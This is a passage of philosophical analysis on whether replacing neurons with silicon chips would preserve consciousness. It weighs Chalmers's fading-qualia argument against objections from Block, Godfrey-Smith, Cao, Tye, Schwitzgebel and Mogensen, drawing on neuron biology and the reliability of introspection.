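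These examples may help Block less than they seem to. Inhibition, learning and the control of a complicated body are all things that a nervous system *does*. If chemistry mattered only because it made them possible, a chip that inhibited its neighbours and learned from experience would have everything that mattered. To support his view, Block needs a chemical power that affects experience other than through the neuron's role.

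Block may have a better example in colour vision. In one form of red-green colour-blindness, two kinds of cone both contain the pigment normally found in the first kind. In another form, both contain the pigment normally found in the second. Someone with both genetic variants would have the two pigments swapped, and Block says that, given the genetics, such people should exist. They would act much like anyone else, but on certain assumptions about how the cones connect to the rest of the visual system, red things would look to them the way green things look to other people.

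Block acknowledges that nobody can yet test those assumptions. Chalmers could also reply that his principle applies only to people with the same organization at a fine enough grain. If the swap does reverse someone's experience, he can look for a difference in how their visual system is organized. The case illustrates how experience might differ without an obvious difference in behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone's experience depends on something other than organization.

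SelfAwarePatterns raises the more general difficulty that every realizer also plays a role at some lower level. A potassium channel helps realize the neuron's firing, but it also has its own role, which its proteins help realize. The disagreement between Block and the functionalist may then be about which level matters. Block replies in the paper that if one goes down far enough, one reaches something that isn't computational. That is probably true, but it leaves open where to stop and how a scientist would recognize the right level.

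Block puts the odds at 50 per cent each way. He says that any judgment about an alien or a machine has to start from human beings, and that we could extrapolate from either our computational properties or the mechanisms beneath them, with no reason to prefer one to the other. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 draft, offers a reason to think that our own biology isn't special. It argues that the universe probably contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, that they have substantially different substrates, and that it would be odd if we were among the few lucky enough to be conscious. Even if this is right, species with an unfamiliar chemistry might share the kind of mechanism that Block has in mind, so he could accept the conclusion and remain undecided about the chips.

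### Molecules that come and go

A defender of Chalmers's principle can reply to Block that ordinary brains already show that realizers don't matter. Cells constantly replace their proteins, and ions constantly cross their membranes. Experience doesn't come and go with these changes, so it can't depend on a brain's exact molecular make-up. Anyone who thinks chemistry matters must therefore say which chemical differences matter. Functional organization seems to provide the only principled answer, which is that a difference matters if it changes how the components affect one another.

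The constant replacement of molecules shows that no particular molecule is essential, which hardly anyone denies, but it doesn't show that the *kind* of process is inessential. When a cell replaces a protein, it usually makes another of the same kind. The gas in a candle flame also changes from one second to the next while the candle goes on burning, but it doesn't follow that an electric candle with the same flicker is burning.

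Aizawa and Gillett describe studies of dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron where many synapses sit. In adult animals most spines are stable, but a small percentage appear or disappear over a few months, and others change in length and width within days. These changes probably affect how strongly signals pass from one cell to another, so they change function as well as structure. If experience survives them, then by the same reasoning the finer details of functional organization don't matter either. A defender of Chalmers's principle can accept this, since Chalmers allowed that a coarser description might be enough. But then constant change gives us no reason to prefer function to chemistry, because both vary in detail while staying the same in broad outline.

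An ordinary brain keeps both its general organization and its electrical and chemical signaling as its molecules turn over, so we can't learn which of the two experience depends on by observing ordinary brains. The replacement story is supposed to separate them, which is why Chalmers needs his argument about the half-replaced patient and can't rely on molecular turnover instead.

Function is one non-arbitrary place to draw the line, but there are others. Chalmers sets the grain by behaviour, which is a clear standard. Block could draw the line at the movement of ions, at chemical synapses or at some mechanism nobody has thought of. Each of these is a principled distinction in chemistry or biology. A chemist, for example, can tell whether a device works by moving ions without having any opinion about consciousness. Block doesn't claim to know which distinction matters for experience, and he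 says it would take a breakthrough to find out why biology matters, if it does.

All of this supposes that one could remove a neuron's chemistry and keep its role. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes the view that computers can't match the broad abilities of conscious animals from the view that they could match them and still lack consciousness. Block's argument concerns the second possibility. A keynote abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP 2026) objects to Block's framing of the debate on the grounds that roles and realizers are "inextricably related" in living, conscious beings. If that is true of neurons, chip B may be possible only in a simplified description, such as a table with five rows. A real neuron's use of glucose might affect its timing and its ability to learn, so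 engineers who left it out might change the signals too.

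## Whether a chip could preserve a neuron's function: Godfrey-Smith, Cao and Chalmers

Step 5 of the numbered argument was hard to believe because it required a chip to keep every power of the neuron, even its weight. One can defend the second horn more modestly by granting that only some of a neuron's powers belong to its function, and then arguing from biology that silicon would lack some of those. On this view, the trouble with the replacement story is that nobody could build the chip it describes. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), and Rosa Cao, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, both argue along these lines and present their views as kinds of functionalism.

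### Sameness of function comes in degrees

Philosophers usually ask whether the right organization is enough for a mind or must also come in the right material, a framing that makes it hard to see why the material should matter. Godfrey-Smith thinks this choice doesn't arise, because the usual artificial candidates "will not do the same things" as a living brain, and so differ from it in function as well as in material.

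Godfrey-Smith doesn't deny that machines can learn or perceive, and he rejects Searle's view that they only simulate these things. "Learning" is a coarse description, and a robot that fits it really does learn. But every learner also learns in a particular way, and a robot's way differs greatly from an animal's. Experience has coarse and fine features too, such as being in pain and being in a particular kind of pain. A coarse likeness between a robot and a person is therefore weak evidence about whether the robot's experience would be like the person's.

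Chalmers chose a grain of description fine enough to determine what a system does and would do. Godfrey-Smith points out that behaviour can also be described at different grains, so we don't know how finely to describe the brain until someone says how finely to describe the behaviour. For example, two people who reach for a glass do the same thing on a coarse description, but different things if you track their hands to the millimetre.

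Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, applies this to a passage in the book *Reality+* where Chalmers imagines a "perfect simulation" of a brain, which includes any physical process that affects how the brain functions. Suppose some process takes a millisecond longer in the copy. How accurate must the timing be for the copy to count as perfect? Godfrey-Smith calls the question ill-posed, because there are only degrees of functional similarity. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, adds that functionalists have tended to ignore time. Microsoft Word runs faster on one computer than on another, and we still say that it runs on both.

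He is right that "perfect duplicate" means little without a stated tolerance, but we can state one. No two planks are exactly the same length, yet a carpenter can cut two to the same length to the nearest millimetre. Functionalists can adjust their principle accordingly. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defines functionalism as the view that systems with similar organizations have correspondingly similar mental properties. Godfrey-Smith considers this weaker principle and replies that a device of metal and silicon couldn't come close enough for us to infer much from the similarity. So it matters how large the differences would be.

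### A chip that fires 0.3 milliseconds late

Suppose a neuron fires on average 10 milliseconds after its input arrives, and the chip replacing it takes 10.3 milliseconds (these figures are invented). Nobody would notice the delay from one chip. But if surgeons replace a chain of a hundred neurons, each of which fires only after the one before it, the last chip fires 30 milliseconds late.

Godfrey-Smith draws on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies the brains of flies. In van Swinderen's view, one neuron can take part in several groups, and when it fires determines which group it acts with. A late spike may therefore contribute to the wrong pattern. As chips replace more neurons, Godfrey-Smith expects small differences to accumulate both in the brain and in what the person does, "First a little, then a lot". People change over time even without surgery, so he compares a history in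 which the neurons stay with one in which chips replace them, and says that the two would diverge. In the dancing qualia case, he expects some sudden change in thought and behaviour, at some level of detail, each time the switch flips.

Godfrey-Smith treats outward differences, such as a slightly different hand movement, as signs of many inner differences. He thinks the inner differences change experience, not the hand movement itself. If he is right, the systems between the person and Robot are not functional isomorphs, and the series Chalmers needs cannot be constructed. Joe, the half-replaced man at the basketball game, would then resemble a drowsy person, whose experience fades as his functioning changes.

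However, the resemblance is weak if the differences are tiny. A Joe who is a few milliseconds slow still reasons well and insists that the uniforms are bright red. If he sees only tepid pink, he is about as badly wrong as he was in Chalmers's version. To explain how Joe's experience could fade, Godfrey-Smith needs differences large enough to affect how Joe thinks, or he has to reject what Chalmers assumes about introspection.

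The delays in the example also add up only because every chip is late by the same amount. If the chips were early or late at random, typically by 0.3 milliseconds, most of the errors would cancel, and a chain of a hundred would typically be off by about 3 milliseconds. Engineers could remove a constant delay if they knew about it. Timing alone is therefore not a strong reason to think silicon must fail, but neurons do much more than fire on time.

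### Gas, glia, fuel and change

Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with different physical make-ups share psychological properties. Cao thinks this seems less likely once we know what brains do. The more things a part has to do at once, the fewer materials can do them all. Almost anything heavy can hold a door open, but far fewer things can also let light through and float.

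Nitric oxide, the gas that chip A didn't release, doesn't fit a common picture of the brain, in which a neuron collects signals and either fires or doesn't, and everything else just keeps it alive. According to Godfrey-Smith, diffusing molecules of this kind alter how readily synapses change and where neurotransmitter receptors sit, and blood vessels and glial cells also release and take up these molecules. A replacement chip would have to release the gas and respond to it, or do something else with the same effects on the same cells.

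Glia also do more than support neurons. Cao cites studies in which astrocytes, which are star-shaped glial cells, regulate synapses and, in fruit flies, directly control behaviour such as the startle response. She also cites a 2013 experiment in which Han and colleagues grafted human glial progenitor cells into the forebrains of newborn mice, and the mice learned better as adults. Chalmers said that if glia matter, chips will replace them too. This is a fair answer, but it makes the engineers' task much larger.

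If Cao is right that evolution has left the brain's metabolism and its information processing inextricably intertwined, Chip B may lack more than the neuron's weight and its use of glucose. Because it runs on a battery, it may also fail to send some of the neuron's signals. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, which neurons and astrocytes also use as a signal. Lactate, which cells produce when they break down glucose, carries signals too. A similar molecule cannot always replace one of these. Adenosine, which cells make from ATP, and the related molecule guanosine both act on neurons, but Cao notes that their effects only partly overlap.

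Neurons also change as a result of their own activity, so a neuron given the same stimulus again doesn't simply repeat its earlier pattern of firing. Cao counts these internal changes among a neuron's outputs because they affect how it will respond later. One might ignore them when describing what a brain does in a few hundred milliseconds, though perhaps not if it is adapting to a steady stimulus, but they matter when describing how it learns. Godfrey-Smith observes that computer engineers take care that their components don't change just from being used, unless a program calls for it.

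Finally, some brain activity occurs on a large scale. Ions move rhythmically across the membranes of many cells, too weakly to set off spikes, and produce the brain waves that an electroencephalogram picks up. On van Swinderen's view, these oscillations make spikes more or less likely, and spikes also alter the oscillations. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment by Grabowska and colleagues, who showed flies a large and a small object flickering at different rates. A fast rhythm in a fly's brain tended to synchronize with the flicker of the larger object, which flies usually prefer. When the experimenters stimulated a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, the rhythm synchronized with that object's flicker instead.

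Chalmers connects neighbouring chips digitally. Chips joined this way would not contribute to the oscillations, so the remaining neurons nearby would lose something that affects when they fire. The engineers could try to calculate the missing effect and pass it on digitally. If they succeeded, they would have preserved the neurons' role even though part of the oscillation was gone. Anyone who still insisted on a real oscillation would be agreeing with Block that experience may depend on more than the role.

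### How much this evidence proves, and why Cao remains a functionalist

Cao suggests that silicon might be ruled out simply because nothing made of it can do all of a neuron's jobs at once. She doesn't claim that a neuron's chemistry matters in itself, and compares it with the brain's greyish-pink colour. The colour has no function, but there is probably no set of green-looking materials that could do everything a brain does, so a green duplicate is probably impossible.

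Cao argues that although a computer may in theory be able to calculate the effects of any chemistry, this may be useless in practice. Simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A simulation that runs far enough behind the real chemistry may be impossible in the time and space available, even though it is mathematically possible.

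The evidence shows that many processes affect the brain's activity, but it is less clear how much each matters. A commenter on *No software/hardware separation in the brain*, a forum post about similar findings, asks for proof that such a mechanism plays a *major* computational role. The brain may have enough redundancy to compute much the same thing without it, or a little extra code may replace it. This demand is reasonable, and the fly and mouse experiments only partly meet it. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith fails to connect metabolism with experience, largely because metabolism is modular. If its parts are fairly separate, engineers might also be able to replace some without disturbing the rest.

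Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, suggests a compromise in which living cells may be crucial to how a nervous system works, but its functions may still be multiply realizable at a middle scale. A tornado, similarly, keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. Cao doubts that whole minds have such middle-scale descriptions. She is more hopeful about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, where fewer of the brain's functions are involved and artificial networks have had some success.

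Cao remains a functionalist because she thinks biology matters only for what it does. Pelczar contrasts her with Block, who thinks biology may contribute something to consciousness apart from its function. Cao thinks instead that perhaps only biology can perform the function. If silicon could do all the same things, her argument would give no reason to deny that it had a mind. She also rejects the complaint that functionalism without multiple realizability isn't worth the name. Whether psychology can ignore the brain's physical details is an empirical question, and she thinks functionalists shouldn't decide it without evidence.

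Cao's view also helps functionalists answer critics who describe absurd systems with the right organization and no apparent mind, such as Block's "Blockhead", a machine that looks up every response in a vast table. Cao argues that these systems are misdescribed, because nothing built that way could have the right organization. The same answer would apply to the population of China example. But if functionalists use it there, they can't simply stipulate that silicon chips have the right organization.

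### Chalmers's first reply: the principle is conditional

In 1995 Chalmers considered the objection that no silicon chip could perform even a neuron's local function, perhaps because that function is uncomputable. He saw little evidence for this, but his main answer was that it wouldn't matter even if it were true, because organizational invariance is only a claim about what any functional isomorph would experience if there were one.

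Chalmers's principle is that systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences. Only a system with the same organization but different experiences, or none, could refute it. Showing that a material can't reproduce the organization would not. Chalmers makes this point about Searle's suggestion that a patient who received silicon implants might slowly become paralysed. Such a patient would no longer have the original organization, so the principle wouldn't apply.

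He adds that practical obstacles, such as a lack of room in the skull, do not weaken the thought experiment. Gradual replacement, he says, will surely be possible between *some* pairs of systems. It would be arbitrary to accept the principle for those pairs and reject it for all others. One can imagine, for instance, replacing someone's neurons with engineered cells that use a different transmitter. If the cells affected one another just as the neurons did, Chalmers's questions about the half-replaced patient would arise even though no silicon was involved.

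This reply works as a defence of organizational invariance. Cao says that her case is compatible with the principle, since she asks only what could have a brain's organization, not what follows from having it. But the reply does not help Chalmers's argument against an identity theorist. If only living neurons and things very like them could make up an isomorph of a human brain, the theorist could accept the principle and keep the identity theory.

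### Chalmers's second reply: a copy need only be as exact as the brain

Chalmers's other reply is that a chip doesn't have to match a neuron exactly. He first gave it in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993, and returned to it in *The Conscious Mind*. He was answering people who think that brain processes are continuous, so that a digital copy, which rounds numbers off, must lose something. In a chaotic system, even a small rounding error can lead to large differences later. His answer has four steps:

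1. Brains are noisy. Random fluctuations swamp any detail beyond a certain precision, perhaps one part in 10¹⁰ on a suitable scale, so no mental capacity can depend on such detail.
2. A copy that is accurate to that level, or a little beyond it for safety, therefore does as well as the brain itself can reliably do.
3. The copy may still behave differently from the brain on a particular occasion. But it will do something that the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different.
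4. If necessary, the copy can include an approximation of the noise as well.

Chalmers concludes that, for duplicating our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". He raised this passage against Godfrey-Smith at one of Godfrey-Smith's 2023 talks.

The invented neuron can illustrate the reply. Suppose it fires 10 milliseconds after its input on average, but the delay varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 milliseconds. About two-thirds of its spikes come between 9.5 and 10.5 milliseconds after the input. If a chip fires after 10.3 milliseconds, the neuron could have done the same had the noise been a little different.

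In a chain, though, this is not enough. If each chip is late by δ on average, n of them are late by nδ. If the neurons' delays vary independently with standard deviation σ, the delay along the whole chain varies by only σ√n. So the chips' lateness, measured against the normal variation of the chain they replaced, is

nδ / (σ√n) = (δ/σ)√n.

This delay is 0.6 standard deviations for one chip, which is well within the noise, but 6 for a chain of a hundred. The signal then arrives 30 milliseconds late in a chain whose timing normally varies by about 5. If the variation follows a bell curve, the neurons would be that late by chance about once in a billion times.

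Chips that always took 10.3 milliseconds would also be too regular, and the patient might repeat movements more precisely than any person does. But Chalmers can avoid both problems by requiring each chip to match the neuron's delay in both average and variation, as his fourth step allows. A chain of such chips, however long, would behave like the original chain.

Godfrey-Smith answers that the noise is a functional feature of living systems, and that comparing single operations misses what happens over time. A neuron's own activity and the biological processes around it keep changing the "program" it follows. The neuron that takes 10 milliseconds today might take 9.6 next month. A chip that copied today's delay, noise included, would by then be wrong, and its errors would affect how its neighbours changed. Godfrey-Smith thinks Chalmers has drawn attention to another functional difference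 between brains and machines, and hasn't shown that we may speak loosely of functional identity.

This is a good objection to a chip with fixed responses. A better chip would change as the neuron would have changed. Chalmers's definition of functional organization allows this because it lets each component have as many states as necessary, so anything about a neuron's past that affects its future can count as part of its present state. The chip would then need to keep track of the gas, the glia and the fuel, at least where their effects exceed the noise. This brings back Cao's worry about the resources required. Nobody knows whether silicon could do all of that in the space of a cell and at the speed of a brain, and philosophers can't settle the matter by describing a chip that does.

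### Does the story assume that chips can match neurons?

Some critics say that Chalmers begs the question at the first replacement, because treating a chip and a neuron as interchangeable already assumes, on a small scale, the principle of organizational invariance he is trying to prove.

But "interchangeable" can mean that the chip has the same effects on other cells as the neuron, or that it makes the same contribution to experience. Chalmers assumes at the outset only that the effects are the same. Block can grant this and still doubt that the contribution to experience is the same. In an exchange with Michael Tye that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Block lists ways neurons affect one another that might be hard to copy in real time in a small space. For example, transmitters seep slowly through the fluid between cells, and many kinds of molecule pass through direct openings from one neuron to the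 next. He then sets these difficulties aside and assumes that the scenario is possible.

Chalmers says little in favour of his assumption. He points out that we already have prosthetic arms and legs, expects prosthetic eyes, and sees no reason in principle why there couldn't be a prosthetic neuron. But a prosthetic arm only has to do a few of the things an arm does, and nobody expects it to release the same chemicals. Cao and Godfrey-Smith give specific reasons to think a neuron would be harder to replace.

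The premise is therefore poorly supported, but it doesn't beg the question, because biologists and engineers can investigate whether a device has the same effects as a neuron without having any view about consciousness. Likewise, an identity theorist can give a functionalist a reason to agree that chips can't do what neurons do by citing the effects of nitric oxide, but not by saying only that chips belong to a different physical type.

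### What follows for computers

Chalmers wanted his principle to cover computers as well as chips in a skull. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* he argues that one can write any functional organization as a computation, with a variable for the state of each part and rules for how the states change. A machine that implements the computation then has parts that affect one another in the same pattern. To the common objection that a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet, Chalmers replies that being a hurricane depends on air and water, but some properties depend only on organization. A simulation of a system with a causal loop, for example, contains a causal loop. If experience also depends only on organization, the right simulation of a brain would have experiences.

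A complete simulation avoids some of the difficulties that face a single chip, because the chip has to keep up with the living neurons around it, whereas a simulation can pause the other neurons while it computes one. If a computer takes an hour to work out one second of brain activity, the simulated spikes can still occur in the right order and at the right simulated times. Chalmers allows isomorphs to differ in speed, although he admits that one couldn't then swap circuits between them without first speeding up or slowing down one of the systems. For Cao and Godfrey-Smith, how long things take is part of what a brain does, so the slow computer would not be an isomorph. Godfrey-Smith also doubts that a computer reproduces the brain's oscillations by rapidly updating numbers in its memory. He thinks it only represents them, and that a conscious machine would need some physical version of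 the process.

If no silicon system can be an isomorph of a human brain, Chalmers's principle implies nothing about whether computers are conscious. An octopus is not a functional isomorph of a person either, and that is no reason to think it feels nothing. Chalmers expects that computations organized quite differently from a brain could also produce rich experience, but he would need another argument for this.

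The biological evidence is limited in the same way. In 2016 Godfrey-Smith concluded only that we have no reason to think the usual kind of AI system could have experience relevantly like ours. By 2023 he was saying that AI systems would need new hardware, though they might not have to be alive or contain the same materials as animals. This stronger claim depends on his theory that experience arises from the combination of signals between particular neurons and large-scale oscillations. Block has asked him why, if the oscillations matter so much, the flicker of electric lights doesn't obviously affect people's experience, and Godfrey-Smith concedes that this is a good question.

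## Whether the premises about introspection and half-replaced brains assume the conclusion

Suppose the engineers succeed in making chips that each affect the rest of the brain exactly as the original neuron did, even as the brain learns and ages. The series of people with partly replaced brains can then exist, and the argument depends on what we say about Joe, the man halfway along it, who exclaims at the bright uniforms. If his experience has faded, he is badly wrong about it, and Chalmers finds it very unlikely that a rational, attentive being could be so wrong. An identity theorist who accepts that such chips are possible can still ask why we should believe this of someone whose brain is half silicon.

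### Tye's three cases and Block's reply

Michael Tye agrees with Chalmers about the chips but not about functional organization in general. He argues for this in "Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips", a chapter in a 2019 volume on Ned Block's work, which The Partially Examined Life's *Guest Ned Block on Consciousness (Part Two)*, a podcast episode, describes as a variation on the fading qualia argument. According to Phillips (2022), in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Tye compares three systems:

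- A billion people with two-way radios run an artificial body and together duplicate a person's functional organization. Tye thinks this system has no experience, any more than a large company does, and that there would be nothing wrong with dismantling it after an hour.
- Aliens smaller than elementary particles build tiny spacecraft that behave just like our chemical elements, and a human body gradually comes to consist of them. Tye thinks the person is still conscious.
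- Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with functionally equivalent chips. Tye thinks this person is still conscious too.

If the crowd matches the person with the chips in function but has no experience, function can't be all that matters. Tye concludes that history matters as well. Phillips thinks this inference is weak, because Tye never makes clear how closely the crowd matches a person. If it matches only in the ways common sense describes, a difference in detailed psychology could explain the missing experience. If it matches in every psychological detail, it is no longer much like a company, which weakens the comparison with companies.

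In his reply, Block attacks Tye's verdict on the chips. That verdict would trouble an identity theorist whether or not history matters. Block counts ten uses of "plausible" and its variants in Tye's discussion, and complains that Tye appeals to plausibility "at every crucial point".

This doesn't yet show that the argument is circular. Chalmers calls his own reasoning a plausibility argument, and everyone has to rely on plausibility somewhere. But if the only reason to think the patient's experience continues is that the patient goes on talking in the same way, someone who thinks that neurons matter to experience has no reason to agree.

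### People who deny that they are blind

Chalmers does offer a reason. He regards the accuracy of people's judgments about their own experience as an observed fact, not a truth by definition, and as one of the most salient facts we have about consciousness.

Some people seem to be badly wrong about their experience. In Anton syndrome, blind people deny their blindness and believe they are having visual experiences. In his reply to Tye, Block cites anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which people paralyzed on one side of the body systematically deny the paralysis. He calls such cases a "useful corrective" to the idea, which he finds in both Chalmers and Tye, that people's beliefs about their experience can't be massively wrong.

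Chalmers had already answered that people who deny their blindness aren't fully rational. Once an injury has damaged the way someone forms beliefs, he says, "anything goes", and the person might as well believe that the moon is pink. Joe shows no sign of such damage. He talks sensibly, draws normal conclusions from his beliefs, and doesn't make things up without realizing it. He can also still tell similar wavelengths of light apart.

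So these patients refute the claim that nobody can be massively wrong about their own experience, but Chalmers makes this claim only about rational people whose minds are unimpaired. (Block's example is also less direct than blindness denial. A patient who insists that her arm can move is wrong about her arm, and it takes a further step to show that she is wrong about what she feels.)

Restricting the generalization to rational people makes it empty if the only sign that a blind patient is irrational is that he believes he can see. Chalmers needs other signs, such as poor reasoning on other subjects, and how often these patients show them is a question for neurologists. Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to explain why it would be much harder to accept that Joe could be blind without noticing than to accept that people actually have Anton syndrome.

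Block also takes seriously the possibility that a person can have an experience without knowing it. Pautz and Stoljar describe the case of GK, a patient with a brain injury, in their *Introduction* to the same volume. GK can identify a single object on either side, but when there is one on each side, he says he sees only the one on the right. Brain scans showed that an area involved in seeing faces was almost as active when he denied seeing a face on the left as when he reported one. Block suggests that GK may have experienced the face without being able to know that he did.

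GK's brain is damaged, so Chalmers could set his case aside too. But Block's interpretation of it fits a theory about healthy people by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who holds that activity within small regions at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. As Mogensen points out, such activity need not be available to the processes that produce reports, so even an uninjured person's experience could differ from their judgments about it.

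Block therefore has reasons unrelated to silicon for doubting the generalization. Chalmers doesn't beg the question against him merely by asserting it, because the two can argue about the evidence. But that evidence gives Block only limited help with Joe, because GK may have more experience than he knows about, whereas Joe would have much less than he believes. If separate mechanisms produce experience and judgment, presumably either could fail without the other, but GK's case illustrates only one of these failures.

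### Whether Joe's introspection is working

Chalmers excludes the patients because their minds are impaired. He includes Joe, who he says has "no functional pathology" because Joe's processes are functionally the same as the original person's. Mogensen reports that Block challenges this in his 2023 book, *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*. Block says that on a natural reading Joe does have a functional pathology, because the processes he uses to introspect are completely misfiring. Block adds that it begs the question to define pathology so that anyone with normal functional organization is free of it.

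A compass beside an iron bridge illustrates the disagreement. Nothing inside it is broken, since its needle still turns freely and responds to the surrounding magnetic field. But it no longer points north, which is what it is for. Whether the compass is working normally depends on whether that means responding to the field as before or pointing north.

If Joe's experience has faded, his introspection is like that compass. It does everything it did before the operation, but it doesn't tell him what he is experiencing. If "no pathology" means only that Joe's processes do the same things as the original person's, then Joe has no pathology, but it doesn't follow that his judgments are accurate. If it means instead that his introspection tracks his experience, then his judgments are accurate, but an opponent has no reason to agree that he is free of pathology. Block's objection seems right, and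 any identity theorist who expects Joe's experience to fade can make it.

Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs to state his assumptions about introspection more clearly and give them better support. But he wouldn't be surprised if someone managed it, because Joe's case does seem bizarre.

Perhaps Chalmers can do without the notion of pathology and say only that attentive people who reason well are right about their experience. Joe meets that description without any assumption about what his experience is like. The trouble is that everyone on whom the generalization rests has a brain made of neurons. Schwitzgebel (2025), in a blog post on the same page as *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, makes the general point that when we discover what goes with consciousness in humans, we have discovered it only for beings that share the rest of our features. Two generalizations fit the evidence equally well:

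1. Attentive people who reason well are right about their experience.
2. Attentive people who reason well, and whose brains consist of neurons, are right about their experience.

Only the first generalization applies to Joe. It is simpler, and we don't usually add a restriction without a reason. Everyone we have observed also has a liver, but nobody thinks introspection depends on having one. So someone with no settled view about silicon could reasonably count the first generalization as some evidence that Joe is right.

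An identity theorist has a reason for the restriction. If experience is a process in neurons, replacing them can change the experience while the chips keep everything Joe says and thinks about it the same. Chalmers would beg the question against this theorist by insisting on the unrestricted generalization, unless he can give a further reason to think neurons don't matter to introspection.

### Whether Joe judges anything

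Joe is wrong only if he believes his experience is vivid. Searle's horrified patient doesn't believe this of his own experience, but then his horror doesn't affect what he does. Chalmers argues that Joe has no room for beliefs like the patient's, because his remaining neurons are some of those that supported his usual beliefs, and they are doing what they always did. Chalmers says it would take a strange rule for the same organization to produce the thought "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon.

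An opponent could say instead that Joe has neither belief. If beliefs as well as sensations are processes in neurons, a half-silicon brain might not have the belief that the uniforms look bright, and Joe can't be mistaken in a belief he doesn't have. A purely functional account of judgment begs the question against this opponent.

It doesn't beg the question against Block, or against an identity theorist who identifies only sensations with brain processes. Both can agree that Joe believes he sees bright red and still say he is wrong. According to Pautz and Stoljar, Block accepts functionalism about belief and allows that Commander Data, the silicon android from *Star Trek*, has beliefs and desires, but says we have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious.

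### Reports from chips that preserve reports

Joe's testimony can't settle the matter. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) explain why in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, where they criticize a test that Schneider, a philosopher, proposed for silicon chips. She worries that chips might process information as well as neurons do without supporting experience. In her test, surgeons replace a person's brain one small part at a time, and the person introspects after each step. The surgeons stop if the person notices a loss. If the person has noticed none by the last step, Schneider thinks we can conclude that the chips support experience.

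Schneider trusts a person's reports while their brain is being replaced with silicon, but she wouldn't simply trust the same person saying "I'm still conscious" once the replacement was complete. Udell and Schwitzgebel can find no good reason for the difference. If silicon could produce a false report at the end, it could presumably do so just before the end, and they see no reason to assume that any loss of consciousness would come early.

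They argue that this problem arises on any view of introspection. Some philosophers think that a genuine introspective judgment contains the experience it is about, so it can't be mistaken. On that view, a silicon person without experience only does something that looks like introspection, and people late in the series may be doing the same. Others think that introspection is an ordinary process that can go wrong, in which case it might go wrong during the replacement as well as afterwards.

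They give the example of a brain with a module for introspection, which sends queries to other regions and uses the answers to judge what the person is experiencing. Suppose a chip replaces one of those regions, which normally produces the experience of thirst. The chip is designed to send the same signals, so the module receives the usual answer. After careful introspection, the person concludes, "Yes I'm still feeling thirsty", and would do so whether or not the chip supports any thirst. Real introspection is surely more complicated, but a more realistic model would face the same difficulty.

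Probability theory makes the point exact. Let V be the hypothesis that Joe's experience is vivid, F the hypothesis that it has faded, and R his report that it is vivid. By Bayes' theorem,

P(V | R) / P(F | R) = [P(V) / P(F)] × [P(R | V) / P(R | F)].

By stipulation, the chips preserve Joe's reports, so he would report vivid experience on either hypothesis. P(R | V) and P(R | F) are therefore equal, so the last fraction is 1, and neither this report nor Joe's answers to further questions would change the odds.

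Chalmers doesn't need Joe's report as evidence, because he thinks F is improbable from the start. But he is wrong to expect that a report of no change during the dancing qualia operation would be evidence "hard to seriously dispute".

The thirst example should also make F seem less improbable. Joe's error looked astonishing because nothing appeared to explain it, but if his introspection relies on signals that the chips copy, the error has a simple explanation. Schwitzgebel says in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* that he and Block have both argued that we have little reason to trust introspection during the replacement. He calls it "exactly the sort of case where introspection should fail".

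A functionalist will object that the example assumes a region could send the usual signals without thirst. If thirst is whatever plays that role, this is impossible. So the example is no evidence that silicon lacks experience, and only explains why someone who already has doubts about silicon should keep them. Udell and Schwitzgebel say that Schneider's test has an "audience problem", because people who are confident about silicon don't need it and people who have doubts shouldn't be convinced by it. Chalmers's argument may have a larger audience, since someone undecided about silicon could still find it unlikely that a person would be so wrong about their own experience.

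Chalmers warns that if our experience could change greatly without our noticing, it might be doing so now, as the molecules in our brains are replaced. But an opponent can distrust introspection in a half-replaced brain without distrusting it in general. Similarly, it is reasonable to trust a fuel gauge in an ordinary car and distrust it after a mechanic has replaced the tank with a device that copies the tank's signals.

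### Brains with vague boundaries

Mogensen takes a different approach from Block. He shows how a defender of a biological theory could accept that rational, conscious beings are broadly right about their experience and still deny that Robot is conscious. On this account, nobody in the series is wrong about faded experience, because nobody in the series has any. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Call the original person's vivid experience of the game E. Suppose that E is a certain pattern of activity, N, across the whole brain, and that any clearly different experience would be a different whole-brain pattern.
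2. Replacing neurons with chips doesn't change the overall pattern, only the material in which it occurs. So if anyone in the series has a conscious pattern of brain activity at all, it is N.
3. "Brain activity" is vague, because there is no exact proportion of the active matter that has to be neural.
4. So around the middle of the series, there is no fact of the matter about whether the pattern is N, or therefore about whether the person has E.
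5. Throughout the series, it is clear that the person has no experience other than E.
6. So nobody in the series clearly has a pale or muffled experience.

To support the first step, Mogensen cites evidence that conscious experience involves what the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls "a coherent brain-scale assembly", though Dehaene himself sees no reason why a simulation of the right brain structures could not be conscious. Mogensen compares replacing neurons with chips to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold while keeping its shape. At some stage it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

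So it is indeterminate whether Joe sees bright red, and he does not see tepid pink. He still says that he is conscious, but he is not clearly a conscious being who is wrong about his experience. His case also doesn't conflict with the regularity that Chalmers relies on, because we have no uncontroversial cases of indeterminate consciousness to generalize from.

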